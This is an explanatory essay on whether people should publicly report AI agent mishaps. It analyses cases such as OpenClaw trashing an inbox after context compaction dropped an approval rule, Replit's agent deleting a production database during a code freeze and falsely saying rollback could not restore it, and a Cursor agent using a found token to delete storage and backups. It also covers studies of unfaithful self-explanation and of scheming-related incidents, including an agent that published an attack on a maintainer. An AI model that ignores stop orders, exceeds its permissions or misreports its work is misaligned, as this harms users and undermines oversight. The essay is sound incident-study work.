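# Whether AI practitioners should publicly report their own failures with AI agents

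## What an agent mishap is and the ways to report one

An AI agent is a language model with tools and permissions that let it take a series of actions by itself. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent works towards a goal, such as clearing out an inbox or fixing a bug, over many steps, reading files, running commands and checking the results. An agent mishap is an event in which an agent does, or nearly does, something harmful that its user did not want, with no attacker involved. For example, agents occasionally delete the wrong mail, wipe a database or publish something that nobody asked them to publish. The person running the agent usually knows the most about the mishap, and can tell the public, tell a smaller circle, or repair the damage and keep quiet.

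### How a wrong step turns into damage

An agent consists of a model, which only produces text, and ordinary software around it, which engineers call the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model instructions and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. It carries out each tool call the model writes and returns the result so that the model can write the next one. Most tools need credentials, such as a password or an access key, which carry permissions to read, change, delete or spend. An agent's mistake therefore takes effect at once, with the authority of whoever supplied the credentials, and later steps build on it, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no effect until somebody acts on it. For that reason, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's failure as a trajectory of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory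 accesses, while a simpler AI system's failure may involve only one input and one output.

How much harm a mishap causes depends heavily on what the agent can access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive tool access among the causes of incidents. It also cites a case that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made public in 2024, in which an agent with remote command-line access to a computer made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable.

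*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent failures are failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour combines with credentials, tool access and delegated authority. In one of its records, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze in July 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The same command would have had no effect if the agent had held read-only credentials. An honest account of a mishap therefore has to cover what the user had allowed as well as what the model did, and the permissions are often more embarrassing to report than the model's actions.

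An agent can also lose an instruction partway through a task. A language model works from its context, the text it can take in at one time, which includes the user's messages, the model's earlier output and the results of its tool calls. The context has a maximum size, and a long task fills it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how most scaffolds handle this through context compaction. When the context is nearly full, typically at 90 to 95 per cent, the scaffold asks the model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. The agent can reread its files afterwards, so it recovers most of what it needs to finish the job. But an instruction such as "delete nothing until I say so" is usually not saved in a file, so the agent loses it if the summary leaves it out.

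Salle and colleagues measured how many instructions compaction loses, using a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

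In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) experimentally recreated the inbox mishap that Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, made public in February 2026. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval before acting. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

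The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it (8 per cent). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model well behind the best, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. Salle and colleagues used much stronger commercial models, since superseded, and also found that rules went missing.

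### Incidents, near misses and traces

An incident is an event in which harm occurred. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws the line in the same place. In its definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024) set out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

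- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the loss of a production database can qualify as an incident. Near misses are classed separately as AI hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept that division in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

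Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" for both harm events and near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that takes submissions from anyone, also accepts both. However, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. By the same reasoning, an engineer could submit a case in which they killed an agent's process seconds before it would have deleted a database, but probably not one in which a sandbox blocked the same deletion, even though the agent behaved identically.

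The choice of definition matters because near misses can far outnumber incidents that cause harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm. A catalogue that included only harmful incidents would omit most of those reports.

The best evidence about a mishap is the trace, the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results during the task. An investigator can use it to check whether an instruction was still in the agent's context when the agent violated it. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases usually lack such material because it can be sensitive. An inbox agent's trace, for instance, contains other people's mail.

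### Self-disclosure and the acts that resemble it

In self-disclosure, the person or organisation that was running the agent reports the mishap. People easily confuse it with flaw reporting, whistleblowing and complaints about a vendor.

Flaw reporting concerns a weakness in someone else's product. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. Kumar and colleagues class this as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm, because nobody had documented damage to a customer. They class events that no adversary triggered separately, as safety failures, and agent mishaps belong in that class. Wei and Heim define a flaw as a condition of the system that may one day lead to an incident, and an incident as something that happened. People who disclose a mishap also admit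 to a part in it, whereas those who report a flaw earn credit for spotting another party's error.

Whistleblowing means exposing an employer's wrongdoing, usually against the employer's wishes. Wei and Heim exclude it from their study of incident reporting. A mishap need not involve wrongdoing, and the person who reports it is describing an agent they control. But the two kinds of disclosure can overlap. An engineer who publishes her own mistake also exposes her employer if the company wanted to keep the mishap private.

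A complaint puts the fault in the vendor's product. Atherton and McGregor keep mere product criticism out of their database. After an agent deletes a database, the customer can write a complaint or a self-disclosure. A self-disclosure describes the customer's own choices, such as which permissions the agent had, whether a backup existed, and whether anyone was watching. A good account may have to cover both the product's faults and the customer's choices.

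### Who might report

Practitioners differ a good deal in what they are free to say. A researcher at an AI lab may be able to explain a mishap better than anyone, but is usually bound by confidentiality obligations. The story also reflects on the employer's product or a competitor's, and it puts the researcher's reputation for good judgement at risk. At an ordinary company, the trace normally belongs to the employer and may contain customers' data, so an engineer who publishes it without permission could be fired.

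A founder can often decide alone whether to report, but customers and investors will read the post, and some contracts may require the company to notify a customer first. A hobbyist whose agent wrecked a personal laptop is the freest to talk and probably has the least to lose. Drawing on other industries, Wei and Heim write that a primary reason individuals do not report is fear of being identified and of the reprisals or loss of reputation that might follow. They add that this fear persists even when reporting is anonymous.

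### Five routes

| Route | Who reads it | Does it name the reporter? | Who checks the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | Anyone, including journalists | Yes, as a rule | Nobody beforehand; readers can challenge it later |
| Blameless postmortem (a written review that looks for causes in the system and punishes nobody) | Colleagues, and the public if the company releases it | Colleagues often know who was involved; the text blames no individual | Senior engineers |
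| Confidential report | Analysts at a trusted body; others see only the lesson | To the trusted body only, which then removes the name | The analysts, who may contact the reporter |
| Incident registry (a public catalogue of failures with their sources) | Researchers, officials, journalists and the public | Often, if a public source gives the name | Editors compare the record with its sources but seldom investigate |
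| Company or statutory report | Customers, the public or a regulator | It names the company, seldom the employee | The company itself; a regulator may follow up |

Internal review of a postmortem is a weaker check than it may look, because the reviewers are colleagues of the people who wrote it. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company's engineers learn from outages, describes a review in which senior engineers assess whether a draft is complete and goes deep enough into causes.

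Registries work mostly from what others have published, so they can list a mishap that the person involved never submitted. The entries on Yue's case name her and differ on the outcome. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) includes a summary, labelled "AI generated", which states that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* states only that it "reportedly tried" to delete them. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that their database records public allegations and does not independently settle every factual claim.

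The best-known model of confidential reporting is in aviation, where NASA, the US space agency, has collected reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers since 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report, an analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify a point, and staff remove all identifying details before a record enters the public database. Wei and Heim note that follow-up can become difficult or impossible with anonymous reporting, where only the reporters know who they are. Confidentiality does not cover reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached.

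The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents a draft exchange through which organisations would learn confidentially from AI security incidents. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), an Nvidia executive named NASA's system as its model. It is not clear that an individual whose laptop an agent ruined could use such an exchange.

Statutory reports are the only ones on the list that the law requires. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The article applies from August 2026, although amendments have postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Because the duty falls on providers, the article doesn't require a person who merely runs an agent at home to report incidents.

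Wei and Heim give one reason a single reporting channel rarely serves every purpose. A reporting system can aim at learning or at holding someone to account, and people who expect a fine will not volunteer reports that others might learn from.

Whichever way practitioners report a mishap, they give up at least an afternoon and some pride, and sometimes much more. Most of the benefit goes to other people who run similar agents with similar permissions and have not yet had the mishap, since those reporting it have already learned the lesson. The question is whether practitioners should accept that burden to help strangers, and whether some ways of reporting are less of a burden but still let others learn from the mishap.

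## What viral first-person accounts tell and leave out

Posting publicly is the quickest of these routes, and practitioners were doing it before agents became popular products. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris described asking an agent to find his desktop computer on the network and log in to it. He had built the agent himself, as a small program that let Anthropic's model Claude run commands. The agent found the computer and logged in, then kept going with work he had not requested. It started upgrading the machine's software, including the core of the operating system, and edited the file that controls start-up, after which the computer would not start. Shlegeris had left the agent running unattended, and he blamed his own recklessness with agents for the result.

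Summer Yue's February 2026 account has a similar plot and reached millions of people. Jason Lemkin's July 2025 account and Jer Crane's April 2026 account also drew public replies from the companies involved. All three wrote soon after the event, while still finding out what had happened.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. Hers ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and she sent it instructions over WhatsApp. For weeks she had tried it on what she called her toy inbox, which held mail that didn't matter much. It worked well there and she came to trust it, as she explained in a post that Landymore reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*.

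Yue then pointed the agent at her real inbox and asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was far bigger than the toy one and triggered compaction. Yue concluded that her instruction was lost in the process.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted Yue's account with a transcription of the screenshot she attached, which shows the agent running one command after another on her mail. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and killed all the processes there.

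A software developer asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she replied, and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that her first post had close to 10 million views by early March. Elon Musk joined in with a picture of a person handing a rifle to an ape. At Mobile World Congress, a technology fair in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford cited the case on the main stage and asked how anyone could delegate to agents "in a trusted way".

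Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* collected practical advice from commenters, who pointed out that an instruction given only in the chat was almost bound to get lost eventually. A rule in the agent's memory file would have survived compaction. They also told Yue that OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop", but none of her three messages was one.

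The ignored messages are the most alarming part of the story, but the screenshot doesn't establish why the agent kept going. The lines about a plan to "nuke" Yue's old mail were apparently the model's labels for its own commands, not replies to her protests, as Landymore presents them in his account of a quarrel. In the transcription, they begin with a hash sign, which marks a command-line comment that the computer skips. The model may have read her messages and continued anyway, or the scaffold may have held them back until the agent finished its run. These faults would need different repairs, and the trace would be needed to tell which one occurred.

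### How much mail the agent deleted

Accounts of the damage diverged almost at once. On the day of the post, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the agents had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", and Crawford repeated this in Barcelona. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) put the loss at more than 200 emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* described thousands of messages vanishing from her professional correspondence, whereas Tom's Hardware reported that the mail was personal. The OECD monitor gave the number as "hundreds", and the AI Incident Database recorded only an attempted deletion.

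Yue's own posts support a narrower claim than most of these. She wrote that she had watched the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox, which describes what the agent was doing but not how far it got. The broadest command in the screenshot targeted everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list, so even a completed run would have left some mail. In a later message to the agent, Yue wrote that she couldn't get it to stop until she killed the processes. The agent replied that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails".

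The best-known figure, "hundreds", appears to come from that reply, which makes it the agent's own estimate. Neither "200" nor "thousands" appears in the posts that Çıtak and IBTimes UK reproduce. The commands in the screenshot operate on a Gmail account. Archiving a message there does not delete it, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days before erasing them. The posts support the claim that the agent moved a lot of mail, perhaps hundreds of messages, to the trash or the archive without permission, so "entire inbox" is too strong and "attempted to delete" is probably too weak. They don't establish that Yue permanently lost any of it.

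Çıtak's retelling also misreports how the agent stopped, which matters more than the error in the count. In Çıtak's version, the agent eventually recognises its mistake, writes itself a new rule and stops. By Yue's account, it stopped because she killed it, and the apology and the new rule came afterwards. Anyone who read only Çıtak's version could conclude that a runaway agent will correct itself if left alone long enough.

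### Lemkin and Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent and posting about it as he went. On 18 July he wrote that the agent had deleted his live production database during a code freeze. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin asked how anyone could use such a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

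The agent's messages made the situation look worse than it was. The agent wrote that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. Lemkin tried it anyway and reported in a further post, which LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". The Stack quoted a description of the function as covering database changes, so the agent had been wrong about a basic feature of its own product. SaaStr later attributed the error partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

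Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July. He confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "unacceptable". He also promised Lemkin a refund, NDTV reported, and said Replit would conduct a postmortem. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on an app would no longer touch live data. It also improved rollback and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and chat but not change anything. SaaStr counted 72 hours from the incident to the announcement.

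The accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on who recovered it. Fortune credits Lemkin. A Fast Company article, quoted in the Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit and adds that this was "not a catastrophic software failure". Later summaries often omit the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the case under a title that ends in "Loss of Production Data". Seven months after the event, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* said that the agent had deleted a company's "code base", rather than its database.

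### Crane and PocketOS

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 he published a long post about Cursor, a coding tool he was using with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, he had given the agent a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent hit a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

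The agent did this with an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and wrote that he had not known it could also delete storage. The volume turned out to hold the production database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so a single nine-second call deleted both the database and the backups. The newest other backup Crane could find was three months old, and he spent the weekend helping customers reconstruct their bookings.

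Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this should not have been possible, and the company restored the data. The agent had used an older interface that deleted volumes immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard delayed deletion so that customers could change their minds. Railway then added the delay to the older interface.

Crane's first claim correctly described what he could recover himself but was wrong about what Railway could recover. Lemkin made a similar mistake when he believed what the agent told him about rollback. People tend to post when they are most alarmed, which is usually before they have tried every backup or heard from the vendor. Even an honest first post is therefore a poor guide to how much damage will last, and the correction seldom reaches as many people as the original.

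### What the three accounts contain

The table scores each practitioner's public account, including follow-up posts, on seven items a stranger would need in order to learn from the mishap.

| Item | Yue (OpenClaw) | Lemkin (Replit) | Crane (PocketOS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Full: suggest mail to archive or delete | Full: build an app around a contacts database | Full: routine job in a test environment |
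| Model and version | Partial: names the agent but not the model | Partial: names the agent but not the model | Full: Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Permissions | Partial: the screenshot shows that the agent could trash mail | Partial: the agent could change live data | Full: a token with wider powers than its owner knew |
| Trigger | Full: the move to a much larger inbox | Partial: mostly the agent's own explanation | Full: a credentials problem |
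| Safeguards | Full: an instruction in the chat, then stop messages | Full: a code freeze and repeated instructions | Full: written rules for the agent, and backups on the same volume |
| Recovery | None: unclear whether she restored the mail | Full: rollback worked | Full: Railway restored the data |
| Cause | Partial: compaction, with a doubt left open | Partial: Replit supplied the missing piece | Partial: solid on the token, weaker on the agent's reasons |

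The missing model names matter because OpenClaw is a scaffold that can run with many different models, and some of them may retain an instruction much better than others. A reader who runs OpenClaw with another model can't tell from Yue's posts how worried to be.

Permissions offer the simplest lesson in all three cases but get less attention than they deserve. Yue wanted only suggestions, so read-only access to her mail would have been enough. Lemkin's code freeze was also only an instruction, with no technical control to enforce it, since Replit had no planning-only mode at the time.

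Yue was more careful about the cause than most people who retold her story. When someone suggested that other instructions might have pushed the agent to act, she answered that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its files. "Maybe I missed something," she wrote, and said she hadn't figured this part out yet. Çıtak presents compaction as the established cause. The experiment by Wang and colleagues makes Yue's diagnosis plausible, but their agent occasionally deleted mail even when the instruction had survived, so compaction may not be the only cause.

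### Why an agent's "confession" is weak evidence

In all three cases, the user asked the agent to explain what it had done and then published the answer. Yue's agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Replit's agent attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results and called it "a catastrophic failure on my part". Crane's agent listed the safety rules it had broken and stated that it had guessed when it should have checked. Such passages are quotable, and Crane referred to his agent's answer in the title of his post.

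The agent's "confession" is hard to reconcile with Yue's own diagnosis that compaction had removed her instruction not to act. If it had, the agent could not have remembered the instruction while it was deleting her mail. Landymore reports that Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act. That question contained the instruction, so the model could have answered yes based on the question alone. Most outlets printed both the confession and the diagnosis without comment.

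A model usually has no record of why it did something beyond the text in its context. When someone asks it for a reason, it produces an answer that fits the question, whatever remains of the conversation and any logs it can open. If the logs are intact, it may well list its commands correctly. It is less likely to explain correctly why it ran them, because the logs may not include the reasons.

Several experiments have compared models' explanations of their answers with what influenced those answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael, Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a run of examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton,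 Radhakrishnan and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum, while another works out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, which was not the method it had used.

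An accusing question can lead a model to apologise for a mistake it did not make. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had users express doubt about correct answers. The models often apologised, and Claude 1.3 did so on 98 per cent of the questions. Someone who has just lost a database to an agent is likely to ask a far more leading question.

Some evidence, however, suggests that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses, and they did better than a different model trained on the same records. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, and explaining a long run of tool calls is not a simple task. None of these studies used a current model. Newer ones may explain themselves better, though a user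 still needs something outside the explanation to check it against.

In Lemkin's case such a check was available, and it showed that the agent's statement about rollback was false. The agent also claimed to have "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been working with it for nine days. He told Fortune that if an agent reported deleting his database, he would now challenge it instead of relying on what it told him.

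An agent's explanation of its own failure can still be a useful lead. If the explanation cites an empty query result, an engineer can look for that query in the logs, then rerun the task with a different result and see whether the agent still deletes anything. A controlled comparison, such as the one Wang and colleagues made, is much better evidence about cause than the apology Yue received.

Confessions also draw attention to the wrong party. Crawford complained on stage about "accountability laundering", by which she meant companies excusing themselves by blaming the algorithm. A user who leads with the agent's apology can unintentionally do the same, leading readers to blame the agent and forget to ask who issued the token or where the backups were.

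### When a post is the only source

The Replit and PocketOS cases are better corroborated than Yue's because a second party with its own records confirmed each one. Masad and Cooper both had strong reasons to deny that their companies' systems had allowed the deletions, but neither did. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, so no vendor held records that could confirm or correct what Yue wrote.

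Extensive press coverage doesn't make up for this. Goldman, Landymore, Çıtak and the rest worked from the same few posts, and the AI Incident Database entry, dated nearly four months later, cites a single news article. A reader who finds the story in ten places is still relying on one witness. Anyone who counts agent failures from news reports has the same problem.

Yue is still a fairly good witness. She posted under her own name about an error that embarrassed her in her own field, and people seldom invent stories of that kind. A commenter at Tom's Hardware suspected a stunt because OpenAI, a competitor of Meta's, had just hired OpenClaw's creator. This is speculation, and it is hard to see what Yue stood to gain from a stunt. The screenshot also contains dull technical detail that a hoaxer would probably leave out. But none of this shows how many emails went missing, which a count of the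 messages in her trash folder would have settled in a minute.

Some posts describe events that left records outsiders can inspect. Landymore mentions a researcher in OpenAI's Codex group who claims to have lost $450,000 through an OpenClaw agent. He had given it a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X, and it sent all its tokens to a stranger who begged for money. Cryptocurrency transfers normally appear on a public ledger, and the stranger also begged publicly, so a reader could probably confirm that the tokens moved and when. The dollar figure is less certain because it assumes that somebody would have bought all the tokens at the quoted price. Readers have only the researcher's word for what he had told the agent about giving money away.

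Outsiders can often verify what happened but seldom what caused it. Deleted records, failed services and money transfers leave traces on systems that other people can see. The instructions, permissions and contents of the model's context would help others avoid the same mishap, but they usually sit on the poster's own machine.

### Why the posts are worth having anyway

Despite these faults, posts have achieved things that slower routes would struggle to match. Yue's post is dated 23 February, and the next version of OpenClaw is numbered 2026.2.24. Its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list new phrases that stop the agent at once, including "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that" as an exact match. Two of Yue's three messages would now stop the agent. The notes don't mention her, so the connection is an inference, but a coincidence seems unlikely. The Openclaw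 Newsletter covered her story and the new stop phrases in the same issue.

Replit moved almost as fast, and its main change helped more than the one user who complained. Separating development from production protects customers whatever causes an agent to delete something, as does Railway's delay on deletion. If Lemkin and Crane had written to customer support instead of posting publicly, they might well have got their data back, but the chief executives would have been much less likely to reply in public and describe what their companies were changing. A vendor can treat a private complaint as one customer's bad luck, which is harder to do when prospective buyers can read the complaint.

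Posts also give concrete details that tend to get lost when a case is summarized. Yue gave the wording of her instruction, the size difference between her two inboxes and the messages that failed to stop the agent. Those details were enough for Wang and colleagues to build an experiment around her case, and for commenters to suggest a fix that other users could make the same day. Most people had probably never heard of compaction before they read about her inbox, but anyone can understand the warning "My agent forgot that it had to ask me first," and her account shows what that forgetting looks like in practice.

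Without such posts, people would also learn about agents mainly from satisfied users. Goldman sets Yue's story beside a viral essay by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote that his agent does eight hours of work while he sleeps. That essay is no easier to verify than Yue's post. If enthusiasts publish their successes and everyone else keeps quiet about failures, newcomers will give agents more access than they should. Posting about failures is therefore a reasonable response to these success stories, even though both kinds of account are unverified.

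The last benefit, and the hardest to measure, is that an ordinary engineer has less reason to feel ashamed of a rookie mistake when a director of alignment has admitted one. Tom's Hardware scolded Yue at some length, then gave her credit for having "the guts to admit" what she had done, adding, "We've all been there." It is easier to speak up after someone else has, but whether many readers went on to admit their own mishaps is unknown.

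These benefits depend heavily on who is posting. Yue's job title and Lemkin's following among software buyers drew attention to their accounts. A hobbyist with forty followers could write a more careful account than either of them and get no response. Publicity also steers vendors towards fixing whatever looked worst. The stop messages were the most dramatic part of Yue's screenshot, and OpenClaw changed how it handles stop messages. The same release notes list no change that would keep an instruction like hers from being lost in compaction, which she believed was how the problem started.

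## What counts of public reports show about agent risk

Researchers now collect hundreds of posts like Yue's, Lemkin's and Crane's and publish monthly totals. A total may rise because agents are getting out of hand, as headlines suggest, but it also rises when more people use agents or when more of the people who have a mishap post about it. Nobody can tell from the total alone which of these happened.

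### How failures turn into a count

A simple model separates the possibilities:

reports = runs × failure rate × chance of a report

People who ask about agent risk usually want to know the failure rate, which is the share of runs (single tasks given to an agent) that end in a mishap. To calculate it from a count of public reports, they would have to divide the count by the number of runs and by the share of mishaps that somebody makes public, and they rarely know either number.

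Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains that before researchers can count an incident, somebody has to notice it, recognise that it matters and post about it. A user whose database has vanished notices the loss and recognises that it matters within seconds. If an agent says that a test passed when it never ran it, the user may not find out for months, and may then mistake the problem for an ordinary bug.

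Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents cause 10 dramatic failures and 1,000 dull ones in a month. Users post half of the dramatic failures and one in a thousand of the dull ones, which makes five dramatic reports and one dull report. Dramatic failures are 1 per cent of the failures but 83 per cent of the reports, so an engineer who set priorities by the number of reports would spend most of their time on dramatic failures. That could still be the right choice if a dramatic failure does several hundred times as much damage as a dull one, but the engineer can't judge that without knowing how many dull failures there are.

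Changes over time are just as easy to misread. Suppose reports rise 4.9-fold in five months, while the number of runs grows 2.5-fold and users become 1.5 times as likely to post about a mishap. The failure rate has then risen about 1.3-fold, or 4.9 ÷ (2.5 × 1.5). If runs had grown fourfold instead, the failure rate would have fallen to about 0.8 times its earlier level, even though reports increased. The 4.9 comes from a real study, but the other multipliers are invented.

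### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published that study, *Scheming in the wild*, in April 2026. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may meet only half of that definition, such as an agent openly disregarding an instruction. The count therefore includes many agent mishaps, and Yue's inbox is among the published examples. It also includes chatbot behaviour, such as Grok telling a user for months about review queues that did not exist.

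The researchers narrowed the posts down in four stages:

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening by a cheap language model | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring by a stronger model, keeping 5 or more out of 9 | 895 credible reports |
| Merging of reports about the same event | 698 incidents |

The search required a mention of AI, a word suggesting either deception or shock, and an image or a link to a shared chat, because the researchers wanted transcripts rather than complaints. They told the screening model to keep borderline posts, since a later stage would remove any kept by mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its screenshots and scored it from 0 (irrelevant) to 9 (unambiguous evidence of something serious).

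Posts needed a score of at least 5 to pass. A post scored 5 if the evidence was clear and a scheming-related explanation was more likely than a mundane one, even if the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the source was somewhat doubtful. To merge duplicates, the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, then looked for posts about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. They checked 14 viral cases by hand.

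The total depends heavily on the pass mark. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8, and none scored 9. With a pass mark of 6, the total would have been 182. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer maintainer turned the change down, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

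The researchers tested whether a model could do the scoring by comparing nine models with the consensus of two human experts on 52 posts. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and their consensus, which is about as high as one could expect on a task where experts differ.

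The check tested much less than the model then had to do. The researchers picked the 52 posts to include both good examples and irrelevant ones, but in the real stream the model had to reject more than 99 per cent of posts. If it wrongly passed one post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 credible reports would be false alarms, and 52 posts are too few to detect an error rate that low. Such errors would inflate the total but probably wouldn't produce the rise over time, because false alarms would grow only as fast as the number of posts screened.

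### The rise and the latest figures

Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. To test whether people were simply talking about AI misbehaviour more, they checked how much the other sets of posts had grown. Screened posts rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,450 a month, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, so incidents grew much faster than general complaints about AI. A significance test also ruled out day-to-day noise as the explanation.

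Growth in use could explain much of the rise. Someone who switches from a chatbot to a coding agent can now post a screenshot of an AI system deleting files against instructions, the kind of evidence that scores a 5. As more people switch, the share of posts that pass will rise even if each agent behaves no worse. OpenClaw and several more agentic models were also released during the five months of the study. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could reflect wider adoption, more capable models, changed reporting habits or a greater tendency of models to misbehave, and that their data can't separate these explanations.

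The researchers acknowledge other limits too. They don't know how much agents are used in total, so they can't calculate an incident rate. They searched only X, whose users lean towards technology professionals. Developers at companies often can't share transcripts, less technical users may not recognise strange behaviour, and screenshots can be faked. The researchers conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, but only AI developers' internal data could show by how much.

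The project continues as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Observatory's August update, gives 158 incidents for June 2026 and 306 for July. The Observatory counted 338 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The running total reached 1,664 by 9 August. Several outlets date all of these incidents to 2026, although the study's data begin in October 2025.

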